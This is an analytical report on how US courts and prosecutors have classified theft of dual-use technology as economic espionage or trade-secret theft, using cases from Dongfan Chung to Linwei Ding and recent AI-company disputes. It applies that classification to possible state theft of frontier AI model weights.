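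The American designations reflect different concerns. The June letter treated two models as dangerous in the wrong hands rather than as valuable assets. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic itself a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Other statements are partly economic, such as the reference to "national economic security" in Biden's order and Lutnick's remark about American leadership. When American officials say that losing a model would harm national security, they may partly mean that foreign companies would catch up. A government that stole the model to help its companies catch up would have the aim that the pledge forbids.

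### The label as evidence of a security motive

An accused government could accept all this and still use the label as evidence. It would say that it took the model for its security services, and that the United States had explained why a security service would want it.

The 12 June letter supports this defence best, because one of its two legal grounds concerns likely users. Lutnick invoked a power that applies when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military-intelligence services, and the regulation names China among the countries concerned. Mayer Brown considers that public knowledge of the models' offensive abilities gave this risk a factual basis. The 2024 memorandum also helps the defence, because it says that foreign states want American AI for their own national security. The United States could not easily dismiss a security motive as an invention after these statements.

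The letter makes a security motive believable, but it cannot show that a particular thief had one. It would have looked the same whether a Chinese software company or a Chinese military unit had planned to steal the model on 13 June. Measurements from AISI's cyber tests already make a security motive believable. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and it restricted access for Canadians as much as for Russians, so it is weak evidence of who wanted the models and why.

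The date of the theft also matters, because officials who ordered a theft in May 2026 could not have been influenced by a letter from June. They could have read Anthropic's descriptions of what its models can do, but Anthropic uses those descriptions to advertise the same abilities to businesses.

How much the label helps also depends on which rule for mixed motives applies. It supports a defence under the main-purpose rule, but not under the any-purpose rule if investigators can show that officials also meant to help a company. The memorandum does not rule out mixed motives, because it mentions foreign states' support for their own AI industries in the same passage as their national-security aims.

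## How did American prosecutors classify theft of dual-use technology before AI?

American prosecutors chose between charging economic espionage (section 1831) and trade-secret theft (section 1832) mainly based on evidence of who would benefit, and they often charged both. They did not have to classify a theft as commercial or security espionage, because neither is a crime under that name. Export-control charges depended on what the thief took rather than who would benefit. Eight cases, most of them involving technology with both commercial and military uses, illustrate the difference.

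| Case | Technology | Who took it | Who stood to benefit | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongfan Chung | Boeing data on the space shuttle and the Delta IV rocket | A Boeing engineer | China's government, through its aviation officials | Economic espionage; acting as an unregistered foreign agent | Conviction in 2009; 188 months in prison |
| Walter Liew and Pangang | DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment | A businessman working with former DuPont employees | State-owned companies, including Pangang | Economic espionage; trade-secret theft | Liew: conviction in 2014, 15 years. Pangang: years of litigation over immunity |
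| Five army officers | Westinghouse reactor designs; emails and business data from other victims | Chinese military hackers | Chinese companies, including state-owned ones | Economic espionage; trade-secret theft; hacking | Indictment in 2014; no trial |
| Su Bin | Data on the C-17 military transport and fighter jets | Hackers in China, with Su's guidance | Buyers in China, probably military | Conspiracy to hack and to export military data illegally | Guilty plea in 2016; 46 months |
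| Sinovel | AMSC's software for controlling wind turbines | An AMSC engineer whom Sinovel recruited | Sinovel | Trade-secret theft; wire fraud | Conviction in 2018; $1.5 million fine and $57.5 million for AMSC |
| Xu Yanjun | GE Aviation's composite fan blades | A Chinese intelligence officer, who failed | China's government and aviation industry | Economic espionage; trade-secret theft | Conviction in 2021; 20 years, cut short by a prisoner exchange in 2024 |
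| Fujian Jinhua | Micron's memory chips | Former Micron employees, according to prosecutors | Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company | Economic espionage; trade-secret theft | Acquittal in 2024 |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | GE's turbine seals and other turbine parts | A GE engineer | His own companies in China and the state bodies behind them | Economic espionage; trade-secret theft | Conviction on one count in 2022; 24 months |

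### Charges that depended on the beneficiary

The Sinovel case was the simplest. Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, recruited an engineer at its American supplier AMSC, and in 2011 he copied the software that controlled the turbines' electrical systems. Sinovel then used the software without paying for it, including in four turbines in Massachusetts. A state-owned industrial group held shares in Sinovel, but prosecutors charged the company with trade-secret theft rather than economic espionage, so they had to show a benefit to Sinovel but did not have to show one to China.

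Prosecutors charged Walter Liew with economic espionage for stealing a commercial secret because he sold it to state-owned companies. In the 1990s China wanted to replace its old process for making the pigment titanium dioxide and turned to Liew, an American citizen, who hired two retired DuPont employees, according to JD Supra. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) reports that Liew and his company sold DuPont's secrets to state-owned Chinese companies. The charge did not require the pigment to have a military use, because a state-owned company can be a foreign instrumentality.

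Prosecutors also charged Pangang, the state-owned group that bought the process. Its companies spent years arguing that they were part of a foreign state and therefore immune from prosecution. State ownership helped prosecutors charge economic espionage, but it also gave Pangang a defence that Sinovel could hardly have used.

In the Fujian Jinhua case, the Commerce Department focused on American security, while prosecutors focused on who had gained from an alleged theft. In October 2018 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Jinhua on the grounds that its memory chips could threaten the survival of American suppliers to the military. A few days later the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing Jinhua of using secrets from Micron, an American chipmaker, to enter the memory market.

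Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, and prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charges against it. Jinhua's state ownership had allowed them to charge economic espionage, but a judge acquitted the company in 2024 after a bench trial because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's secrets.

Xu Yanjun was an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Police arrested him in Belgium in April 2018 after he tried to meet an employee with information about composite fan blades, according to Courthouse News Service. Prosecutors charged him with both offences. John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, called the case part of an "overall economic policy of developing China at American expense", but he also accused China of stealing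 American "firepower".

In another indictment, the Department of Justice alleged that Xu's employer, China's Ministry of State Security, collected military and political information and also targeted intellectual property that could help Chinese companies. His job there therefore doesn't show whether the commercial or the security motive was stronger. GE used composite fan blades in airliner engines, so a commercial aim is plausible, but prosecutors did not have to rule out a military one.

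Dongfan Chung took papers on several military aircraft, including the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter. Federal agents found more than 300,000 pages at his home, according to *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011), the Ninth Circuit decision rejecting his appeal. But prosecutors based the economic espionage charges on only six documents, four about a shuttle antenna that NASA never installed and two about the Delta IV rocket.

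To convict the man, who was collecting these documents for a government, prosecutors had to show that they were trade secrets, which meant proving that their secrecy had economic value. They succeeded partly because a Boeing engineer testified that some of the antenna documents would reveal Boeing's relative costs to a competitor, and the judges inferred that the competitor could use them to underbid Boeing.

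Letters from the 1980s were the best evidence that Chung meant to help China. Gu Weihao, a senior official at a Chinese aviation ministry, had asked him about the space shuttle and a 150-seat airliner. A manager at a Chinese aviation trading company had asked about aircraft and armed helicopters. Graber noted that the foreign-agent charge required proof that Chinese officials directed or controlled Chung, whereas economic espionage required only proof that he intended to benefit China. The judges upheld his convictions for both.

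### Charges that depended on the technology

Su Bin, who ran an aviation business in Canada, told hackers in China which people and files to target at American defence contractors and helped them steal data on the C-17 transport aircraft. He pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included violating the Arms Export Control Act. That law makes it a crime to wilfully export anything on the US Munitions List, including technical data, without a licence.

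An arms-export charge does not depend on who benefits. Su admitted that he hoped to make money by selling the data, but he would have committed the same offence if he had given it away. The law also does not protect the owner's business, and Boeing itself could have broken it by emailing the same files to a customer in China. Boeing had tried to sell a civilian version of the C-17, so some of the data arguably had commercial uses, but the military aircraft's data stayed on the arms-export list.

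An export charge against a thief who sent model weights abroad would depend on the export controls in force that day. BIS never enforced the AI diffusion rule, and Lutnick addressed his June 2026 letter only to Anthropic, so prosecutors probably could not have used either against a thief. Trade-secret charges do not depend on export controls, and prosecutors have already brought them against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in a case over AI technology.

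### Five army officers accused of stealing for companies

The strongest evidence that a state thief can commit commercial espionage comes from the indictment in the U.S. District Court's *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014). All five defendants were officers in Unit 61398, part of the Chinese army's signals-intelligence department. A grand jury in Pittsburgh accused them of a hacking conspiracy that began in about 2006. The six victims all had business or trade disputes with Chinese companies at the time:

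- **Westinghouse** was building four reactors for a Chinese state-owned company. In May 2010 Sun Kailiang stole designs for their pipes, and he later stole executives' emails about how to negotiate with that company.
- **SolarWorld**, a solar-panel maker, was pursuing a trade case against Chinese competitors when Wen Xinyu stole its production costs, cash-flow figures and lawyers' advice.
- **U.S. Steel** was about two weeks from a preliminary ruling in a trade case when Sun sent its staff emails containing a link to malicious software. Wang Dong then stole a list of more than 1,700 computers.
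- **Allegheny Technologies**, a specialty-metals maker, had a joint venture with a state-owned Chinese company. The day after a meeting of the venture's board, Wen stole the passwords of at least 7,000 employees.
- **The United Steelworkers**, a trade union, was campaigning against Chinese trade practices when Wen stole emails about its strategy.
- **Alcoa**, an aluminium company, had announced a partnership with a Chinese state-owned company about three weeks before Sun targeted its managers. Unidentified hackers later stole at least 2,907 emails.

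Chinese companies also hired the officers' unit for information-technology services. Between 2006 and 2009, the unit assigned Huang Zhenyu to work for a state-owned steel company, and he built the company a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including information about American companies. Investigators rarely find such direct evidence that a military unit works for businesses.

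In eight of the 31 counts, prosecutors accused the officers of obtaining information "for the purpose of commercial advantage and private financial gain". The full title of the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* also includes "for Commercial Advantage". In *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*, Holder said the hacking appeared to have no purpose except to help state-owned companies and other Chinese interests.

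Sixteen months before the 2015 pledge, the United States was publicly treating theft by uniformed officers as commercial. A government accused of stealing a frontier model could not claim that the theft was for security just because uniformed officers carried it out. It would have to explain what the officers were going to do with the model.

However, no court has tested the allegations. China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). The Los Angeles Times (2014) expected no arrests because China was unlikely to hand over its citizens.

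In emptywheel's *The Real Story Behind 2014 Indictment of Chinese Hackers* (2015), the American journalist Marcy Wheeler argued that the case had less to do with stolen technology than the government claimed. She pointed out that only one theft, of the Westinghouse pipe designs, led to charges of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The economic espionage count named China, rather than a particular company, as the beneficiary. Most of the other charges involved spying on trade disputes and negotiations, which she argued the United States does too.

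Wheeler was right that the technology theft was narrow, and the prosecutors did not allege that the pipe designs reached a competitor. But section 1831 requires a foreign government, instrumentality or agent as beneficiary, so it is not surprising that they named China in that count. They also charged the theft of the same file under section 1832, alleging that the officers intended someone other than Westinghouse to benefit economically.

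The pledge also covers "confidential business information", which fits SolarWorld's costs and Westinghouse's negotiating plans. Before the pledge was published, Wheeler noticed that Obama's adviser Ben Rhodes had added confidential business information to the usual American complaint about proprietary technology.

### Was the reactor maker also a security target?

Westinghouse worked on nuclear technology, which can power warships as well as cities, and other victims made metals with military uses. China could argue that its army had a security reason to learn about these companies, even if the officers also helped Chinese businesses.

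Westinghouse's contracts with the Chinese state-owned company prohibited the buyer from using some of the transferred technology for military purposes, according to the U.S. District Court indictment. The clause makes a security motive for stealing reactor technology easier to believe, because Westinghouse would have had little reason to prohibit military use unless it thought someone might want it.

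The stolen files fit a commercial motive better than a military one. Prosecutors alleged that the pipe designs would let a competitor build a similar plant without paying for much of the research. A navy would have little obvious use for pipe routes through the buildings of a large power station, and even less for emails about Westinghouse's bargaining position. The other victims also suggest a commercial motive. A solar-panel maker and a trade union are unlikely military targets, but like Westinghouse they were in negotiations or disputes that mattered to Chinese companies.

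American prosecutors used a different kind of law when they were concerned about the nuclear technology itself. In 2016 they charged Allen Ho, an engineer working for the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Company. Space War's *US charges China state power company over nuclear conspiracy* quotes a Justice Department official alleging that Ho recruited American experts to help produce special nuclear material in China without the Energy Department's permission. Special nuclear material includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Prosecutors also accused Ho of conspiring to act as an unregistered foreign agent.

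Ho's lawyer said the government was describing a consultant's ordinary work, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016). Another consultant, Carl Olson, had earlier worked on Westinghouse's authorised transfer of the same reactor technology to China. He asked FBI agents, "This is commercial, why is this a problem?" A commercial purpose was no defence to the nuclear charge against Ho, because the law required permission for the assistance whatever its purpose. Ho pleaded guilty to that charge in 2017 and received a two-year sentence.

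Dual use therefore weakens Holder's claim that the officers had no reason other than to serve companies, though they may still have been serving them. The evidence supports a commercial motive under the any-purpose rule and probably under the main-purpose rule. It does not show whether the army would have hacked Westinghouse without that motive, but prosecutors did not need to know, because neither trade-secret offence requires the motive to be the only one.

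### How much state support was enough in the Zheng case?

Xiaoqing Zheng helped design seals for General Electric's steam turbines in New York. He and his nephew also started a company in China to develop seals for aircraft engines and ground-based turbines, and Zheng managed a second one. According to the Second Circuit's August 2024 decision in *United States v. Zheng*, he hid 40 encrypted GE files inside a picture of a sunrise in July 2018 and emailed it to himself. He flew to China the next day.

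The jury convicted Zheng only of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It acquitted him on four counts of completed economic espionage or trade-secret theft and could not agree on the other seven. After the trial, he argued that at most he was trying to make money in an industry that China happened to favour. On appeal, he argued that section 1831 requires intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated.

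Judge William Nardini, writing for the Second Circuit, rejected Zheng's argument that Section 1831 requires a foreign government to sponsor the theft. The section mentions a foreign government only as the intended beneficiary, and nothing in its text requires the government to act. Nardini wrote that "a volunteer spy is just as guilty" as one whom a government recruits. Zheng had relied on a statement by senators that enforcement agencies should not apply the section to foreign corporations without evidence of government-sponsored intelligence activity. Nardini read the statement as advice to prosecutors about companies with no link to a government, not as a limit on the law.

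This is broader than the Ninth Circuit's commentary to its model jury instruction, which calls for evidence of state involvement. But Nardini could cite the Ninth Circuit's own Chung decision in support, because Graber had written there that a defendant's intent alone was enough.

The judges then had to decide whether the jury had enough evidence that Zheng intended to benefit China or knew that he would. They relied on several kinds:

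- **National plans.** China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 and its Made in China 2025 policy both gave priority to aircraft engines and turbines. A political scientist testified that local governments were expected to help carry out the national plans.
- **Zheng's own words.** In an application to a provincial government, his company described how its seals would fill a gap in China's technology. In a draft report to local leaders, Zheng asked them to give a "national key technology project" special attention.
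- **Money and contact with officials.** The application was for a project needing about 620 million yuan. Zheng's nephew told him in a message that a provincial committee had approved a direct investment fund of 50 million. Other messages mentioned visits by a governor and a Communist Party secretary.
- **State partners.** The companies had signed or drafted research agreements with two public universities and an institute belonging to a state-owned engine maker.
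- **The stolen files.** They concerned turbines and included designs for the kinds of seals that Zheng's companies wanted to make.

The Second Circuit found that the jury could conclude from this evidence that Zheng wanted to help the Chinese government reach its industrial goals, or knew that his plan would do so. The jury could also conclude that he wanted to benefit a foreign instrumentality. The universities and the engine institute could qualify as instrumentalities, and so could Zheng's own companies, because a jury could find that the government sponsored them. His hope of personal profit did not matter, since he could intend to benefit both himself and China.

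A business plan that fits government policy would be weak evidence of economic espionage by itself, because Chinese companies in favoured industries have good reason to cite that policy when they apply for subsidies. The political scientist's list of Made in China 2025 priorities included AI, so if fitting the policy were enough, a thief who founded almost any Chinese AI company could be guilty of economic espionage. The case against Zheng was stronger because the funding, official contacts and draft agreements all concerned the same technology as the stolen files.

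On appeal, the judges had to interpret the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted Zheng. They did not decide for themselves whether he meant to help China. Another jury could hear similar evidence about an AI engineer and acquit.

### Where the eight cases fall on the grid

The grid from the 2015 pledge classifies these thefts differently than the charges do. Chung, Liew, the army officers, Su and Sinovel all acted before the pledge, so their places in the grid show the kind of theft and don't imply that anyone broke the pledge.

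| | For commercial advantage | For security ends |
|---|---|---|
| **A state steals, or knowingly supports the thief** | The army officers; probably Xu; Liew, if officials knew that he was selling stolen secrets; Jinhua, if the allegations had been true and officials had known | Probably Su; Chung, at least in part |
| **A private party steals, without a state's knowing support** | Sinovel; Zheng | None |

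Some of these placements are uncertain. Liew's customers belonged to the state, but a state-owned company can buy stolen technology without ministers knowing it was stolen. The same uncertainty applies to Jinhua, and the judge in that case found no proven theft. Su is in the security column because the hackers wanted data on military aircraft, though Su himself wanted money.

Chung's case is the hardest to classify. In 1979, before the officials made their requests, he sent engineering materials to a Chinese professor and wrote that he wanted to contribute to China's modernisation. By 1985 he was answering requests from state bodies, so he had moved from volunteering to working with the state. The requests covered both armed helicopters and an airliner, so part of his work counts as commercial.

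Zheng belongs in the private commercial square because the officials who supported his companies may not have known that he was stealing from GE. Section 1831 required the jury to consider only what Zheng intended or knew, but the officials' ignorance would decide whether China had broken its pledge. If an engineer stole a frontier model for a state-funded company in the same way, an American jury could convict him of economic espionage without any evidence that China had broken the pledge.

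## When is theft between AI companies purely commercial?

Theft between AI companies is purely commercial when a private thief takes secrets to help himself or a rival firm build a product, and no state orders, supports or expects to gain from the theft. Seven American cases over self-driving cars and chatbots nearly fit this description. None of the accusers based their case on a benefit to a foreign state, although three of the cases involved engineers accused of taking secrets before joining Chinese companies or while planning to join them.

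| Case | What the accused took, or allegedly took | Where it was going | Law used | Outcome or latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo v. Uber | Google's self-driving car files | Uber | Civil trade-secret law | Settlement in 2018 |
| Anthony Levandowski | The same files | His own ventures and Uber | Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Guilty plea and 18-month sentence in 2020; pardon in 2021 |
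| xAI v. Li | Source code for the Grok chatbot | OpenAI, according to xAI | Civil trade-secret, contract, computer-access and fraud claims | Still pending in June 2026 |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Source code and training techniques | OpenAI | Civil trade-secret law | Dismissal in June 2026; appeal in July |
| Xiaolang Zhang | A 25-page Apple document on a circuit board | Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker | Trade-secret theft | Guilty plea in 2022; 120 days in prison |
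| Jizhong Chen | More than 2,000 Apple files | A Chinese rival, according to investigators | Trade-secret theft | Not-guilty plea; awaiting trial in February 2024 |
| Tesla v. Cao | Source code for Tesla's Autopilot | Xpeng's American unit, Tesla suspected | Civil trade-secret, contract and loyalty claims | Settlement in 2021 |

Most of the civil claims are brought under section 1836, a federal law that lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses it. The owner does not have to show who benefited.

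### Waymo, Uber and Anthony Levandowski

Levandowski was a founding member of Google's self-driving car project and led its work on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. He resigned without notice in January 2016. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019) lists what he allegedly downloaded in the preceding months, including circuit-board schematics, instructions for installing and testing lidar, and an internal tracking document. By then he was involved with two competing companies. One of them became Ottomotto, which Uber agreed to buy a few months after he resigned.

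Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, sued Uber in 2017. They settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo a small shareholding and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Before the settlement, the judge, William Alsup, took the unusual step of recommending a criminal investigation of Levandowski, according to Arkansas Online.

Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts under section 1832, and in 2020 he pleaded guilty to one, which concerned the tracking document, a set of weekly updates on the project's progress. He admitted downloading it to benefit himself and Uber, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Alsup called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution to Waymo.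 President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began his prison term.

Prosecutors alleged no benefit to any state. A Corporate Fraud Strike Force in San Francisco handled the case, not the National Security Division.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaching his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking California's law on computer access and committing fraud. He sold about $7 million of xAI shares three days before quitting, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI says he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, but he has denied wrongdoing.

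Li also faced a criminal investigation. At a September 2025 hearing, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). No charge against him has become public.

xAI sued OpenAI that same month. Eight of xAI's engineers and executives had left in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI alleged that one had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another had copied files including a recording of Musk discussing future products and commercial contracts. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of the employees, but found no alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal or that they had used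 stolen secrets in their new jobs, as Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports.

xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI supposedly wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4, particularly through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for good results. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow another. Asking candidates about their past work is routine, she reasoned, and employers would risk liability at almost every interview if a court treated the question as encouragement to steal (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

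Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) explains why the presentation was not enough. xAI had to show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing trade secrets. xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have taken the label to mean that the recruitment was secret. Even if Li did disclose secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them passively, and Lin held that acquiring a secret requires some action by the recipient.

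xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked for about $1.04 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI brought the claim in bad faith.

Lin's reasoning has a rough parallel in the 2015 pledge, which forbids governments to "conduct or knowingly support" theft. If an engineer brought a stolen model to a ministry uninvited, officials who accepted it would not obviously have conducted or supported the theft, because it was already complete. The case that they broke the pledge would be stronger if they had asked him to bring it.

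Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI's hardware chief told job candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews, and that a former Apple engineer exploited a login flaw to download confidential files while working for OpenAI. OpenAI denies the allegations. In October it agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, after the judge said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI also accused a former employee of sending himself more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device before returning to Apple. These accusations concern consumer hardware rather than models, and so far both companies have treated them as a dispute over products and staff.

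### Engineers leaving for Chinese carmakers

Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards for the computers in Apple's planned self-driving car. In April 2018 he said he was resigning to be near his ailing mother in China and intended to work for Xpeng, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported. Police arrested him at San Jose airport before he could board a plane to China. Prosecutors accused him of downloading a circuit-board document to his wife's computer, and he pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024).

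A Chinese destination did not by itself make Zhang's case economic espionage or bring a heavy punishment. Xpeng said it had no connection with the case. Fortune (2022) describes it as a startup backed by the Chinese internet company Alibaba, so it was a private competitor, more like Uber than the state-owned companies that bought DuPont's pigment process. Zhang was sentenced to 120 days, less than Levandowski, and ordered to pay $146,984 in restitution, according to AppleInsider's *Stealing Apple trade secrets can get you 120 days in prison*.

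Prosecutors charged Jizhong Chen, another engineer on Apple's car project, in January 2019. He pleaded not guilty and was still awaiting trial when Zhang was sentenced, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024).

The case of Weibao Wang, a third former Apple engineer, is harder to call purely commercial. Wang had taken a job with a Chinese company's American subsidiary. In 2023 the Justice Department announced charges against him among the first cases of its Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which aims to keep sensitive technology away from hostile states. Officials were worried about security, yet they charged him with trade-secret theft under section 1832 rather than economic espionage. Charging someone under section 1832 therefore doesn't prove that the government regarded the theft as purely commercial.

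In 2019, Tesla brought a civil suit against a former employee, Cao Guangzhi, but it never sued his new employer, Xpeng. Cao had worked at Tesla for two years and copied Autopilot's source code before joining Xpeng's American unit in January 2019, according to NDTV's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Against Former Employee Over Autopilot Source Code*. He admitted uploading the code to his personal cloud account, and in the April 2021 settlement he paid Tesla and apologised. Xpeng said it had developed its own system independently, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tesla drops lawsuit against former engineer*.

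InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* (2021) overstates what the settlement established. It relies heavily on a statement by Xpeng's American unit, and infers from Tesla's decision not to sue Xpeng that investigators had found no Tesla code in Xpeng's system. That inference is reasonable, but Tesla may have had other reasons to settle. Without evidence that Xpeng used the code, the case shows that an employee copied AI secrets before joining a Chinese competitor, but it shows little about what Xpeng wanted.

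Self-driving electric cars were among the industries Beijing wanted to develop, so prosecutors could have cited national plans against Zhang and Cao, as they did against Xiaoqing Zheng, the General Electric engineer. But in Zheng's case they also had his applications for state money and his messages about officials. Nothing comparable has come to light about Zhang or Cao.

### What made these thefts commercial?

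In most of these cases, the recipient is the strongest evidence that the motive was commercial. Uber, OpenAI and Xpeng all wanted to sell products that would compete with those of the company that lost its secrets, and none was an arm of a state. The thieves, or alleged thieves, were employees with their own careers and money at stake, and no one accused an intelligence service of recruiting them.

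Some of the files also suggest a commercial purpose. Levandowski's weekly updates would show a competitor how Google's project was progressing, and the recording of Musk allegedly revealed xAI's product plans and contracts. Both would be less useful to an army. The technical files are weaker evidence, since lidar instructions, circuit board files and source code could also help a military developer.

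A civil suit reveals little about why trade secrets were stolen. A company sues to recover money or stop a rival from using its secrets, and only the government can bring a criminal charge of economic espionage. Even if xAI had suspected that a foreign state was involved, proving it would have added little to a civil claim under section 1836. Lin's February ruling mentions two former employees who admitted sharing xAI work chats with an unidentified third party. She did not need to establish who that was, because she was deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

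The technology was at least as dual-use as some of the technology in economic espionage cases. Driverless vehicles can carry passengers or military supplies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held races for them in the 2000s to speed up military development, and Levandowski entered a riderless motorcycle in the first race. Grok also has military customers, since the Pentagon gave xAI a contract in July 2025, the summer its engineers left for OpenAI. Zheng's case, over turbine seals, differed mainly in the evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese state. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, another former Google engineer, with economic espionage because they said he meant to do the same.

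On the grid from the 2015 pledge, the completed thefts by Levandowski and Zhang count as private, commercial theft. So would Li's alleged theft, if xAI could prove it. The pledge does not cover private theft, so even many such cases would not put any government in breach. They also would not show that a government would steal a model for the same reasons. An engineer may want a better job or a larger share of a startup, while an intelligence service takes orders from officials with other priorities.

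Civil suits are also a biased sample of thefts. Companies filed 1,552 new federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, and Mondaq reports a sharp rise in those related to AI. But a company usually sues when it knows which employee left and which rival hired that person. If a foreign service copied a model without leaving a trace, the developer would have nobody to sue. Private thefts could therefore dominate the court records even if states were stealing more.

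None of the cases was about a copy of a frontier model's weights, either. A rival who gets source code or training techniques still has to build and train a model. Weights would save a competitor even more time and money, so the business motive in these cases probably applies to them too. But a security service would also gain more from weights, so the balance between commercial and security motives might be different.

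### When a state might be the customer

In October 2026 police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI, on suspicion of hiding a microphone behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law on secret recordings. The FBI is considering whether to add an economic espionage charge because he may have meant to offer OpenAI's information to the Saudi government, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect*. An official said the espionage charge would not depend on the Saudis having recruited him.

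Prosecutors point to Alfozan's frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who allegedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also say that a member of the Saudi military bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and baby after the arrest. His lawyers reply that the buyer was his wife's brother-in-law and did not use military money. They say he will fight the charge, and the investigation may not lead to more charges.

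Under the Second Circuit's reasoning in Zheng's case, he could be guilty of economic espionage as a volunteer if he did plan to sell the recordings to the Saudi government. His purpose could still have been commercial, since the people running the Saudi project might have wanted OpenAI's secrets to build a competing chatbot.

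## What did the courts decide in the Linwei Ding case?

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Seven months later the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of economic espionage, ruling that prosecutors had not proved Ding meant to benefit China's government, or knew he would, when he copied Google's files. Chhabria left the theft convictions in place and sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. Both sides have appealed.

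### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that he copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He took 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, but the trial focused on 105 that prosecutors said contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

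Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three covered TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, along with the machines and software that link thousands of them into a supercomputer. Two covered similar systems built around graphics chips that Google buys from another company. The last two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

None of the categories included model weights. Ding's files could help someone build a computer for training a frontier model, but to get a model he would still have needed investors, engineers and thousands of chips. His pitches to investors became some of the main evidence about whom he wanted to benefit.

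The technology is weak evidence of Ding's purpose. Reuters reported that Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia. But a supercomputer that trains chatbots could also train models for an army.

### Rongshu and Zhisuan

Less than a month after Ding's first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company that made software for AI chips, offered him the job of chief technology officer. It paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022, where he helped Rongshu look for investors.

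By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was running it while still working for Google. Zhisuan planned to sell software for coordinating large numbers of AI chips, and some of the stolen documents covered the same subject. He did not tell Google about either company.

Zhisuan won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator. On 20 November 2023 Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. He pitched the company to investors in Beijing four days later. According to The Wire China, he claimed on one of his slides to be among fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of AI cards. In a document for a Zhisuan chat group, he wrote that the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to China's conditions.

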